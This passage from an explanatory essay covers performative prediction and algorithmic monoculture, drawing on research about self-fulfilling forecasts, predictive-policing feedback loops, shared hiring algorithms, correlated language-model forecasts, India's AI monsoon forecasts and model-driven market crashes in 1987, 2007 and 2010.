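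This loss function is artificial, and the result shows only that such a failure is possible. Perdomo and colleagues had already proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the feedback is weak and the loss isn't very sensitive to the data, but Miller and colleagues argue that in many settings the bound on that distance is too loose to be informative. In their example, retraining reliably arrives at the worst model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, the level at which retraining can stop converging.

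The water forecast has a different fault. At 20 it is stable, and no other forecast would be more accurate, but the town is buying twice as much water as it wants. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) examines how a forecast can be accurate without being useful. He proves that an efficient algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts of social events, even when people react abruptly. Earlier methods only worked if people reacted gradually, which ruled out, for example, a school that gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast falls below a cut-off.

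He then shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated and still predict poorly. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, because the event happens about half the time. But the average squared error is about 0.25, no better than for guesses about a fair coin. If the forecaster always announced 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Always announcing 100% would give the same error. If the event is a hospital closing, the public has a strong preference between those two forecasts that the accuracy score doesn't reflect, and a system that could choose between them would be influencing whether the hospital closes as well as predicting it.

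### Why a good record is weak evidence

Developers normally test a model on past data before they release it. Those data come from a time when people used an older model, or none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model into two parts:

PR(θ) = (loss on old data) + (loss on new data − loss on old data)

A test on past records measures the first part. The second part is the effect of using the model, which does not appear in the records before the model is released. In the water example, the first part was as small as it could be in both versions.

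Waiting for data from after the release doesn't always help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The treatment is expensive and risky, so doctors reserve it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model puts patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant below that threshold, say at 9%. Without the machine, perhaps only 4% survive, so the forecast looks too high, and retraining lowers it to 4%. Meanwhile the machines may improve enough to save a quarter of these patients, but no one finds out because none of them receive the treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model can be accurate and still cause harm.

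To learn what the forecast itself does, someone has to vary it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) proves that data with randomly assigned decisions are enough to learn a predictor that supports good decisions for many different goals. The proof covers cases where a decision changes a person's outcome but not who that person is or who turns up. The website could easily run such an experiment by hiding its forecast in half of the towns. A hospital would find it much harder because it would have to offer a scarce treatment at random.

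### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Announcing a forecast can make it come true, which is called a self-fulfilling forecast, or make it fail, which is called a self-defeating one. For example, when a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Kim and Perdomo give the example of schools that use a model to find pupils at risk of not graduating. If the model gives 100 pupils a 60% chance of dropping out, and extra teaching cuts the number who do to 20, the programme has succeeded even though the forecast was badly wrong.

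Retraining can then undo the improvement. The new data show that pupils like these have a 20% risk of dropping out, so a new model no longer flags them, the school stops the extra teaching, and the dropout rate rises again. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

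Epidemics are the most serious case, because the number of people who respond can be the whole population. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, put a forecast inside the standard SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and removed (*R*) people, the last group having recovered or died. If *c* is the rate of contact and *k* the rate at which infected people leave the group, the number of infections changes at the rate

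d*I*/d*t* = *cSI* − *kI*

Infections grow as long as *cS* is greater than *k*, so anything that reduces contact slows their growth. Record and Pershing let *c* fall as the forecast peak rises, from 1 with no precautions towards a minimum of 0.2, with *k* at 0.1. If nobody reacted, about 67% of the population would be infected at the peak. People who reacted quickly to the current number of infections lowered the peak by about 8%. When they reacted to the forecast peak instead, they lowered the peak by about 12%, and they did not need to react as quickly.

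The two researchers then deliberately made the forecast wrong, multiplying it by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. If people reacted fast enough, an overestimate led to a lower peak than an accurate forecast did, and an underestimate led to a higher one. Unlike a cyclone, an epidemic can grow because a forecast underestimated it, since people have less reason to stop meeting. The percentages are illustrations, because they come from simulations with an assumed response, under which taking precautions always helps, but the direction of the effect seems hard to dispute.

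Record and Pershing ask whether it would be better to publish a forecast that is too alarming. That might work once, but they note that trust builds up over a series of forecasts, and people will probably stop listening to a health service that exaggerates every winter. A more honest option is a projection, which describes what would happen under each of several courses of action. In 2020 Imperial College London projected that millions would die without social distancing. Britain and the United States took significant national action only afterwards, and the epidemic then departed from the worst case. Comparing that projection with the actual deaths doesn't show that it failed, because it assumed no social distancing.

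Projections still depend on guesses about behaviour. *Performative paternalism* points out that the public may respond to bad news with more distancing than modellers allowed for, which can make a forecast of, say, demand for critical-care beds inaccurate. Modellers can try to include the response, but *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) notes that different assumptions about behaviour can fit the same data about equally well and still imply different epidemics. Early in an outbreak, when the forecast matters most, the data provide the least information about how people will react.

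### Patrols and crime records

A forecast can also appear to come true because it changes what people record. In Critch and Russell's fictional hiring story, a prediction of arrest pushes people into crime. Predictive policing can create a similar loop even if only the officers change their behaviour, because police find more crime where they look for it.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm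 would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm's forecasts became more and more concentrated on the places it had already picked.

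No police force acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021), a news outlet, noted that the study didn't use PredPol's actual predictions. Critics objected that the company doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum later replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime is the type of crime for which an independent measure exists. She added that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on where the drug users really are. She is correct about the feedback result, but it does depend on the assumed 20%.

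*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why such a loop runs away. In its model, an officer chooses between two neighbourhoods by drawing from an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Every day she draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. Even when both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the mix of colours settles on a random split that depends on the starting balls, rather than on equal shares.

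If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all her time in the second neighbourhood and none in the first. When patrols are split evenly, 52% of the new records come from the second neighbourhood. Once it gets 52% of the patrols, it accounts for 55% of the new records, and the imbalance keeps growing.

Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with Lum and Isaac's data. Based on estimated drug use, the Oakland area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the area with the second most, and 61.0% when paired with a randomly chosen area. In 1,000 simulated runs of the urn, each lasting 1,000 days, its share moved towards 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it. The researchers also ran 300 simulations of PredPol's algorithm, each covering a year. Its forecasts varied widely between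 runs and didn't settle on the correct shares.

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers record. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, and crime is equally common in both, they'll record nine crimes in the first for every one in the second. Discarding 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's leaves 0.9 of a crime from each area. With this filter, the simulations came out close to the correct shares. But the method assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if reporting is skewed, and there is good evidence that it is.

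The urn also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, sending them where crime is forecast will prevent some of it, even though the crimes they record there appear to confirm the forecast. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports evidence from patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, randomly assigned to be either an algorithm's map or a human analyst's, without knowing which it was. Average levels of patrolling were associated with a 7.4% drop in crime on the algorithm's days and a 3.5% drop on the analysts' days, but the difference was too uncertain to show that the algorithm was better.

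The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Inside the target areas, arrests and recorded crime both roughly doubled under the algorithm, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. The trial is better evidence about practice than a simulation, even though two of the three researchers had helped to develop the algorithm. But it concerns burglary and car crime, which victims mostly report, so there was little scope for the loop that Lum and Isaac simulated. The trial also compared the algorithm with the analysts, not with unbiased policing. Because the maps alternated from day to day while the crime records kept accumulating, a slow feedback loop would probably have affected both kinds of map and so not shown up in the comparison.

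## When does wide use of one model turn separate errors into one failure?

The bottled-water forecast became dangerous once enough people followed it. Wide use of a forecast can also be dangerous when people's reactions don't change what is being forecast. If a thousand farmers each guess when the rains will start, some sow too early and others too late, and the region's harvest barely suffers. If they all follow one forecast and it is wrong, they all sow on the wrong day. Researchers use the term monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, for a situation where most decisions of one kind rest on the same model or on closely similar models.

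### Why shared errors don't average out

Suppose *N* users make errors that average zero over time and have a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between any two users' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To find the variance of the average error, add up the *N* variances, each σ², and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each ρσ², and divide by *N*²:

Variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²]/*N*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

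The table applies this to 100 farmers whose sowing dates have a standard deviation of 10 days around the best date.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average error | Unrelated guesses that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 day | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 days | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 days | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 days | 1 |

Adding users shrinks only the second term. With ρ at 0.5, a million farmers would still have an average error of about 7.1 days.

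Correlation makes users' errors happen together without making any one error larger. Suppose each of 100 flood offices fails once a century. If the failures are independent, about one office fails each year. If the offices share one model, all 100 fail in the same year and none fail in the other 99. The total is the same, so society is worse off only if 100 simultaneous failures do more than 100 times the harm of one. That is likely if the offices normally lend each other pumps, and also when banks with similar risk models all try to sell at once.

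### How a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without the sudden shock that most warnings concern. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm picks the highest-ranked candidate still available, using either its own staff's ranking or an algorithm's ranking that a vendor sells to both. Under two fairly natural conditions, however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever its rival does. Yet when both use that algorithm, they hire worse people on average than if both had relied on their staff.

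For example, suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, a ranking's probability is divided by a fixed number for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose that number is 2 for the staff and 2.2 for the algorithm, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

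| The firm uses | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| The algorithm | 2.282 | 2.239 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whichever method the other firm uses, so both adopt it and get 2.239 each, slightly less than the 2.241 they had before. The algorithm's more accurate ranking raises the average value of the first person hired from 2.43 to 2.48. But the other firm then hires the second person on the same list, who is worth 2.00 on average, instead of someone chosen by its own staff, who would have been worth 2.05.

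This loss is only about 0.1%, and it occurs only if the algorithm's number is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, at least one firm does better to keep its staff, and above it both firms gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in another example, and in one common ranking model sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, for any number of firms, the best possible total is at most twice what firms get when each chooses in its own interest, provided that no candidate has a negative value and each ranking is more likely to be right than wrong about any pair. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) shows that firms can do much better by using a shared ranking strategically than by simply following it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that individual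 accuracy doesn't guarantee a good collective result, but it gives little reason to expect a disaster.

### The case for the defence

Raghavan later reviewed the objections to monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden. They concluded that most of the objections are weaker than they look (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026).

The best-known objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that a person it scores badly has nowhere else to apply. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. The runner-up at one firm becomes the top choice at the next. Some critics care whether a human ever reads the application, but Hedden and Raghavan think this matters little to most applicants who don't get the job.

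If nothing is known about the algorithms, monoculture poses the same risk to any group as separate algorithms do. One algorithm is more likely to rank every member of an ethnic group last than 90 different algorithms are, which could exclude the whole group. But people can miss out under separate algorithms without being last on any list. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, though they add that discrimination may be easier to find in a single algorithm.

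Another version of the objection is that separate algorithms give more people some chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants differ in merit, so fairness may not require a lottery. Even if it does, and the fair odds between two people are 90 to 10, always choosing the stronger candidate is closer to fair than tossing a coin. Monoculture also wouldn't necessarily leave the same people jobless every year, because any decent algorithm considers recent work and new qualifications.

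*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines exclusion in 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a vendor whose algorithms score applicants on how they play online games. Among people who applied to four positions, the algorithms rejected 10% for all four. Among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% for all ten. If each decision had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 42%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

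Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and rejections were close to independent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because those researchers made the applications about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, and even separate algorithms would often agree about the weakest. The pymetrics data show that rejections cluster, but not who ended up without work, so they don't refute the argument about a fixed number of jobs.

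That argument fails where the number of places isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan's example is film awards, which could all go to the same actor. A more serious case would be a shared fraud check for new bank accounts. Banks don't have a set number of accounts to give out, so a false alarm could shut a person out of banking altogether.

One objection to a single algorithm is that it might give people too little agency to improve their chances, and the opposite objection is that it might give them one big target to game. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good shared algorithm would reward new qualifications, and that separate algorithms favour people who have the means to send more applications. Applicants can also game one firm's separate algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that agency doesn't clearly favour either arrangement, which seems right.

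They take the loss of independent information more seriously. Several separate algorithms provide more evidence than one of equal quality, but the advantage shrinks if they make similar mistakes, as human recruiters do when they overrate attractive applicants. Firms also have reason to look for good candidates whom the shared ranking misses. A vendor could also combine many algorithms into one ensemble. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms using such an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms sharing an ordinary algorithm did worse.

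The variance formula shows why the ensemble works. If the 100 farmers pool 100 unrelated guesses and all use the average, each farmer's typical error falls from 10 days to 1, and the group's error stays at 1. But someone has to keep producing 100 unrelated guesses after everyone has stopped using their own. Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether such ensembles are practical.

The objection they find most compelling is that monoculture discourages exploration. If a platform wrongly gives a good candidate a low score, nobody hires her, so no new evidence corrects the mistake. They model this with people who repeatedly choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. An unlucky early run can lead everyone to abandon the better option. They prove that, over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to misidentify the better option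 than people in separate groups.

Real platforms reduce this problem by deliberately trying uncertain options. Hiring also forces some exploration, because only one firm can hire the top candidate. Even so, separate algorithms led to better hires than an ordinary shared one in Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds. An ensemble again led to better hires than either.

Hedden and Raghavan don't analyse sudden failure everywhere, the danger that the comparison with farming first brings to mind. Much of their defence relies on the fact that two firms can't hire the same person, so firms that share a ranking still end up hiring different people. Nothing similar stops a million farmers from sowing on the same wrong day, or forty dam operators from keeping their gates shut on the same night. Simultaneous failure of this kind is the most serious harm to society that their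 critique doesn't rule out.

### Do separately built models fail together?

Buying models from different companies reduces the danger only if the models make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The models had only to give a probability for each question, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the variance formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 models with unrelated errors.

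The correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two people who always answer 50% would have identical errors on every question. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that neither model could have predicted.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth explained the shift. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that the errors did not spread. Metaculus users were much more accurate than the models, and had less reason than most people to copy them.

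*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 113 Metaculus questions and looked for the best combination of five forecasts. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the best score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok 4 was only third best on its own. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were similar enough for either to replace the other. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because there were so few questions.

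Overlapping training data is one likely reason for shared errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing on the same cases. If a mistake comes from random choices made during training, retraining with different ones can help. But if the data contain no examples of some group, every model may fail on that group, and only more data will help. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up one in 1,000 of the population. With 5,000 people, the chance is 0.7%. The AI weather models that erred on the same record-breaking days may have shared a similar gap in their training data.

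### When a less accurate model is worth using

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) calculates when a region would benefit from having some farms use a second-best model. Belgaid assumes that a farm bears a private cost when it applies the wrong amount of fertiliser. If many farms err in the same direction, they also create a shared cost, such as environmental damage, which grows with the square of their average error.

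Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the average squared errors of the best and second-best models, and let λ be the weight of the common cost. As before, ρ is the correlation between the errors of two farms that use the same model. If a small share *x* of farms switches to the second model, private costs rise by *x*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/2 and the common cost falls by about *x*λρ*r*₁. With many farms, and two models whose shared errors are unrelated, switching therefore helps if

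λ > (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/(2ρ*r*₁)

If the second model's squared error is 50% larger and ρ is 0.25, the threshold is 1. Belgaid applied the formula to models for five Moroccan cereal crops, again with ρ at 0.25. The threshold was lowest, at 0.35, for silage maize, where the second model's squared error was about 17% larger than the best model's. It was highest, at 2.34, for irrigated wheat, where the second model's squared error was more than twice the best model's.

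Belgaid then set λ to 20 and spread the farms over three models, allowing average accuracy to worsen by at most 10%. This cut the total modelled cost by 10.89% to 41.53%, depending on the crop. But at those settings, if every farm used the best model, the common cost would be five times the private cost. The threshold helps frame the choice, but the percentages aren't evidence about real farms, because he assumed both ρ and λ and measured accuracy against an existing recommendation service, not against harvests.

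The gains also depended on how different the models' errors were. When the shared errors of different models had a correlation of 0.5, the reduction fell to between 1.19% and 15.94%, and at 0.95 it almost disappeared. A measure of concentration that only counts how many farms use each model would not account for this correlation.

### One monsoon forecast for 38 million farmers

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38.8 million farmers in 13 states text messages with AI forecasts of when the monsoon would reach their area. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* describes how researchers tested seven models on nearly 60 past monsoon seasons. They blended the two best, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS, with more than a century of rainfall records to produce forecasts up to four weeks ahead. That year the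 rains reached southern India early, moved north for about a week and then stalled for almost three weeks, a pause the blended forecast had predicted.

Many farmers acted on the messages. In telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of respondents reported changing how they prepared their land or when they sowed, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. Those figures may not hold for the other 11 states, but even if only a tenth of the recipients acted on the messages, that would be almost 4 million farmers.

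Suppose the forecast had missed the pause and given high odds of early rain. The following numbers are invented. If 40% of a region's farmers sow early, and the dry weeks destroy half of their crop too late for them to replant, the region's harvest falls by 20%. One farmer's loss wouldn't change the price of grain, but a loss shared by 40% of farmers may raise it a lot. If buyers cut their purchases by 1% for every 2% increase in price, the price rises by about 40%. Farmers who followed the message sell half as much at the higher price and earn 70% of their usual income, while those who ignored it earn more than usual. Poor families in the towns pay 40% more for food. Stored grain and supplies from elsewhere would soften the increase, unless the same error had affected the neighbouring regions too.

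Even a correct forecast can move prices if enough people act on it. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, told the university that the forecast had given him the confidence to switch to more profitable crops. If a million other farmers made the same switch, those crops might be less profitable at harvest.

Without the forecast, farmers would have relied mostly on experience and word of mouth. The university's researchers had earlier found that farmers listened for news that the monsoon had reached the southern tip of India, then often waited for it to reach them. In 2025 the monsoon reached the south early, which misled most people into expecting early rain everywhere. Farmers would therefore have shared an error even without AI.

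To compare the two situations with the variance formula, suppose that farmers' errors under the old methods have a standard deviation of 12 days and a correlation of 0.25. With many farmers, the standard deviation of their average error is then 12 × √0.25, or 6 days. A forecast that everyone follows exactly is better for the region if its own standard deviation is less than 6 days, and better for the individual farmer if it is less than 12. The India Meteorological Department has since launched its own AI model, which issues forecasts every Wednesday with an error of around four days, Outlook Business reported. If that is the standard deviation, the model is better for both the region and the individual farmer in this example. But a typical error of four days is weak evidence of how wrong the forecast could be in a monsoon unlike any on record.

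Some features of the programme limit the damage one error could do. The forecasts are local, so a mistake in one state need not affect another. The messages give odds, so farmers with savings may act on them differently from farmers without. The government planned to add Indian physics-based models to the AI blend for 2026, according to Agri Times' *Government Pilots AI-Based Local Monsoon Forecasting to Aid Kharif Sowing*. These probably offer more protection than another AI model trained on the same rainfall records.

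Successful forecasts could weaken another safeguard, as years of reliable warnings did in the valley with the dam. Tiwari said he would rely on the forecasts in future and expected other farmers to do the same, so fewer of them may keep spare seed or sow part of a field later.

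## How have market models helped to cause crashes?

People in a financial market who act on the same model can make things worse for one another, because each sale lowers the price at which everyone else values what they own. By contrast, when farmers follow a wrong forecast and all sow too early, their sowing doesn't delay the rain. Some market models estimate risk and others choose trades, but nearly all rely on a forecast of how prices will move or how easily an owner can sell. In 1987, 2007 and 2010, such forecasts failed for many users at once.

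### Accidents that no single fault explains

The sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some well-designed technologies keep having accidents that nobody foresaw. He blamed complexity and tight coupling, two of the features that can make the rain forecast more dangerous. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee or notice, as can happen when one part serves several purposes or when instruments give only indirect readings. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so steps must follow in a fixed order and a delay spoils the process. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to improvise a repair.

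The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved both complexity and tight coupling. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the plant's controls signaled the valve to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted within hours. Perrow argued that in a complex and tightly coupled system, some combination of common faults like these will eventually cause an accident, because nobody can foresee every combination and there is no time to work one out as it happens.

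| | Interactions mostly foreseeable | Interactions complex |
|---|---|---|
| Loosely coupled | Most factories | A university |
| Tightly coupled | A dam | A nuclear plant |

Perrow placed systems in this scheme by judgement. His theory is hard to refute because it has no measure of complexity other than the number of surprises. It is still useful for deciding where to look for trouble, including in safety devices, since each one adds a part that can interact with the others.

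Markets have become more like the nuclear plant. A trader sees prices but usually can't tell who is selling, why, or how much more they have to sell. Traders who deal in futures, options and shares link the three markets. Lenders demand cash by a fixed hour, and computers react in milliseconds.

### How a small fall forces large sales

Suppose a fund buys shares worth 100, using 10 of its own money (its equity) and 90 that it borrows. Its risk model limits its assets to ten times its equity. If shares fall by 2%, the fund has assets of 98 and still owes 90, so its equity is 8. The limit is now 80, so the fund must sell shares worth 18.

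The limit usually depends on a forecast too. Many banks and funds estimate "value at risk", the loss they expect to exceed on, for example, only one day in a hundred. If equity must cover that loss, and the loss is 10% of assets, equity of 10 supports assets of 100. After some turbulent days the estimate may rise to 12.5%, which cuts the limit from ten times equity to eight. The fund with equity of 8 can then own only 64, and must sell 34 instead of 18.

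One small fund can sell 18 without noticeably moving the price, but if many funds use similar models, their combined sales push the price down again. The table shows the second round of the first case, where the limit stays at ten.

| The first sales lower prices by | Equity afterwards | Each fund must then sell |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2.5% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 4% | 4.8 | 28.8 |

Above 2.5%, the second sale is larger than the first, and the selling reinforces itself much as the bottled-water forecast did. Other people's willingness to buy keeps the price above that point. Each fund's model leaves this out because it treats price changes as events the fund doesn't influence, which is a good approximation for a fund trading alone.

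### October 1987: insurance that everyone claimed at once

Portfolio insurance was a service for pension funds and other institutions that wanted to own shares without risking a large loss. A vendor's computer model, based on options theory, calculated how much to hold in shares and how much in cash at each market level. When prices fell, the vendor reduced the client's exposure to shares, usually by selling index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a basket of shares. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for the US president, reported that these programmes covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of 1987. A typical model called for selling over 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall.

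That rule includes a forecast that there will be buyers at prices close to the last one. Pension funds relied on this forecast enough to buy more shares during the boom, expecting to sell quickly if the market fell.

On Wednesday 14 October, the government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than traders had expected, and interest rates rose. Members of Congress also announced a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, which lowered the share prices of likely targets. The insurers sold futures equivalent to $530 million of shares that day, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the prices of futures and the underlying shares, bought the cheap futures and sold the shares. This spread the selling from Chicago, where the futures traded, to the New York Stock Exchange.

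By Friday evening the market was down about 10%. Even on the lower estimate of $60 billion in insured assets, insurers following the models needed to sell at least $12 billion, and they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one vendor told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could predict the insurers' sales, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at a lower price.

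On Monday 19 October, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that many dealers on the stock exchange did not open trading in their shares during the first hour. The published index still used Friday's prices for those shares, so futures looked cheaper relative to shares than they ever had. Arbitrageurs trusted the index and ordered sales of shares at whatever price they could get. When the shares opened far lower, the arbitrageurs found that the gap had been largely an illusion. From about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures to cover themselves, and the market rallied for an hour.

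After midday, traders could no longer use the exchange's automated order system for arbitrage. Prices in the futures and stock markets stopped moving together, and both markets nearly went into free fall. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% that day and 31% over four trading days. Over those four days, US shares as a whole lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3% of them changed hands. The insurers had counted on what the Task Force called an "illusion of liquidity".

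The danger then spread to the clearinghouses, which guarantee that both sides honour a trade. None defaulted, but some dealers traded less because they feared that one might, or that banks would stop lending. By noon on Tuesday the Dow was just above 1,700, down from more than 2,500 the previous Wednesday, and one futures price implied a level near 1,400. No vendor's model had included a central bank, but the Task Force credited the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, with restoring confidence by making sure that cash was available.

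### August 2007: the same trades in different funds

The losses of August 2007 hit hedge funds whose models were designed to make money whether the market rose or fell. Such a fund buys shares that its model rates as underpriced and bets against an equal value of shares that it rates as overpriced. A general fall in the market costs the fund little, because gains on the shares it bet against offset losses on the shares it bought. The model assumes that mispriced shares will drift back towards normal prices and that the fund can wait until they do.

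*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites the standard account, by the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, as evidence that funds cutting their positions together can cause extreme losses. Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' books, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which buys recent losers and sells recent winners. The simulated strategy lost nearly 7% between Tuesday 7 and Thursday 9 August, about 12 times its usual daily variation. The broad US market rose on the first two of those days.

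They infer that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps because losses elsewhere had led a lender to demand cash. The fund sold the shares its model ranked highly and bought back the ones it had bet against, which caused losses at every other fund with similar positions. Those funds' risk rules then required them to cut back too, by making the same trades. Nobody has publicly identified the first seller, so this remains an inference, but it fits the pattern of losses better than any news from that week does.

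On Friday the simulated strategy regained almost 6%. The forced selling, which few people outside the industry noticed, had apparently run out, and prices moved back as the models had predicted. The models were roughly right about the shares' relative values but badly wrong about whether their users could wait for prices to recover. For every 100 invested, a fund using the simulated strategy without borrowing would have had about 99 by Friday evening. A fund with positions four times as large would have had about 95 if it held on, and 73 if it had sold everything on Thursday.

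### May 2010: an algorithm that mistook trading for demand

US share prices crashed within minutes on 6 May 2010. Schapiro (2010), head of the SEC, which regulates the US stock market, told the Senate that the Dow was already down 161 points by 2:00 p.m. amid worries about Greek debt and the British election. At 2:32 a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index to protect against losses on shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduced the official summary. The investor's algorithm set sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time", according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours, according to MarketWatch's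 *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The algorithm did not forecast prices, but its rule treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers, which it usually is. The first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold a position for seconds or minutes. They soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

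FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official figures. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the futures fell about 3%, and arbitrageurs passed the fall on to shares, as they had in 1987. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, or 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Total volume was therefore about 55,000 contracts, which alone would justify selling almost 5,000 more in the next minute under the 9% rule.

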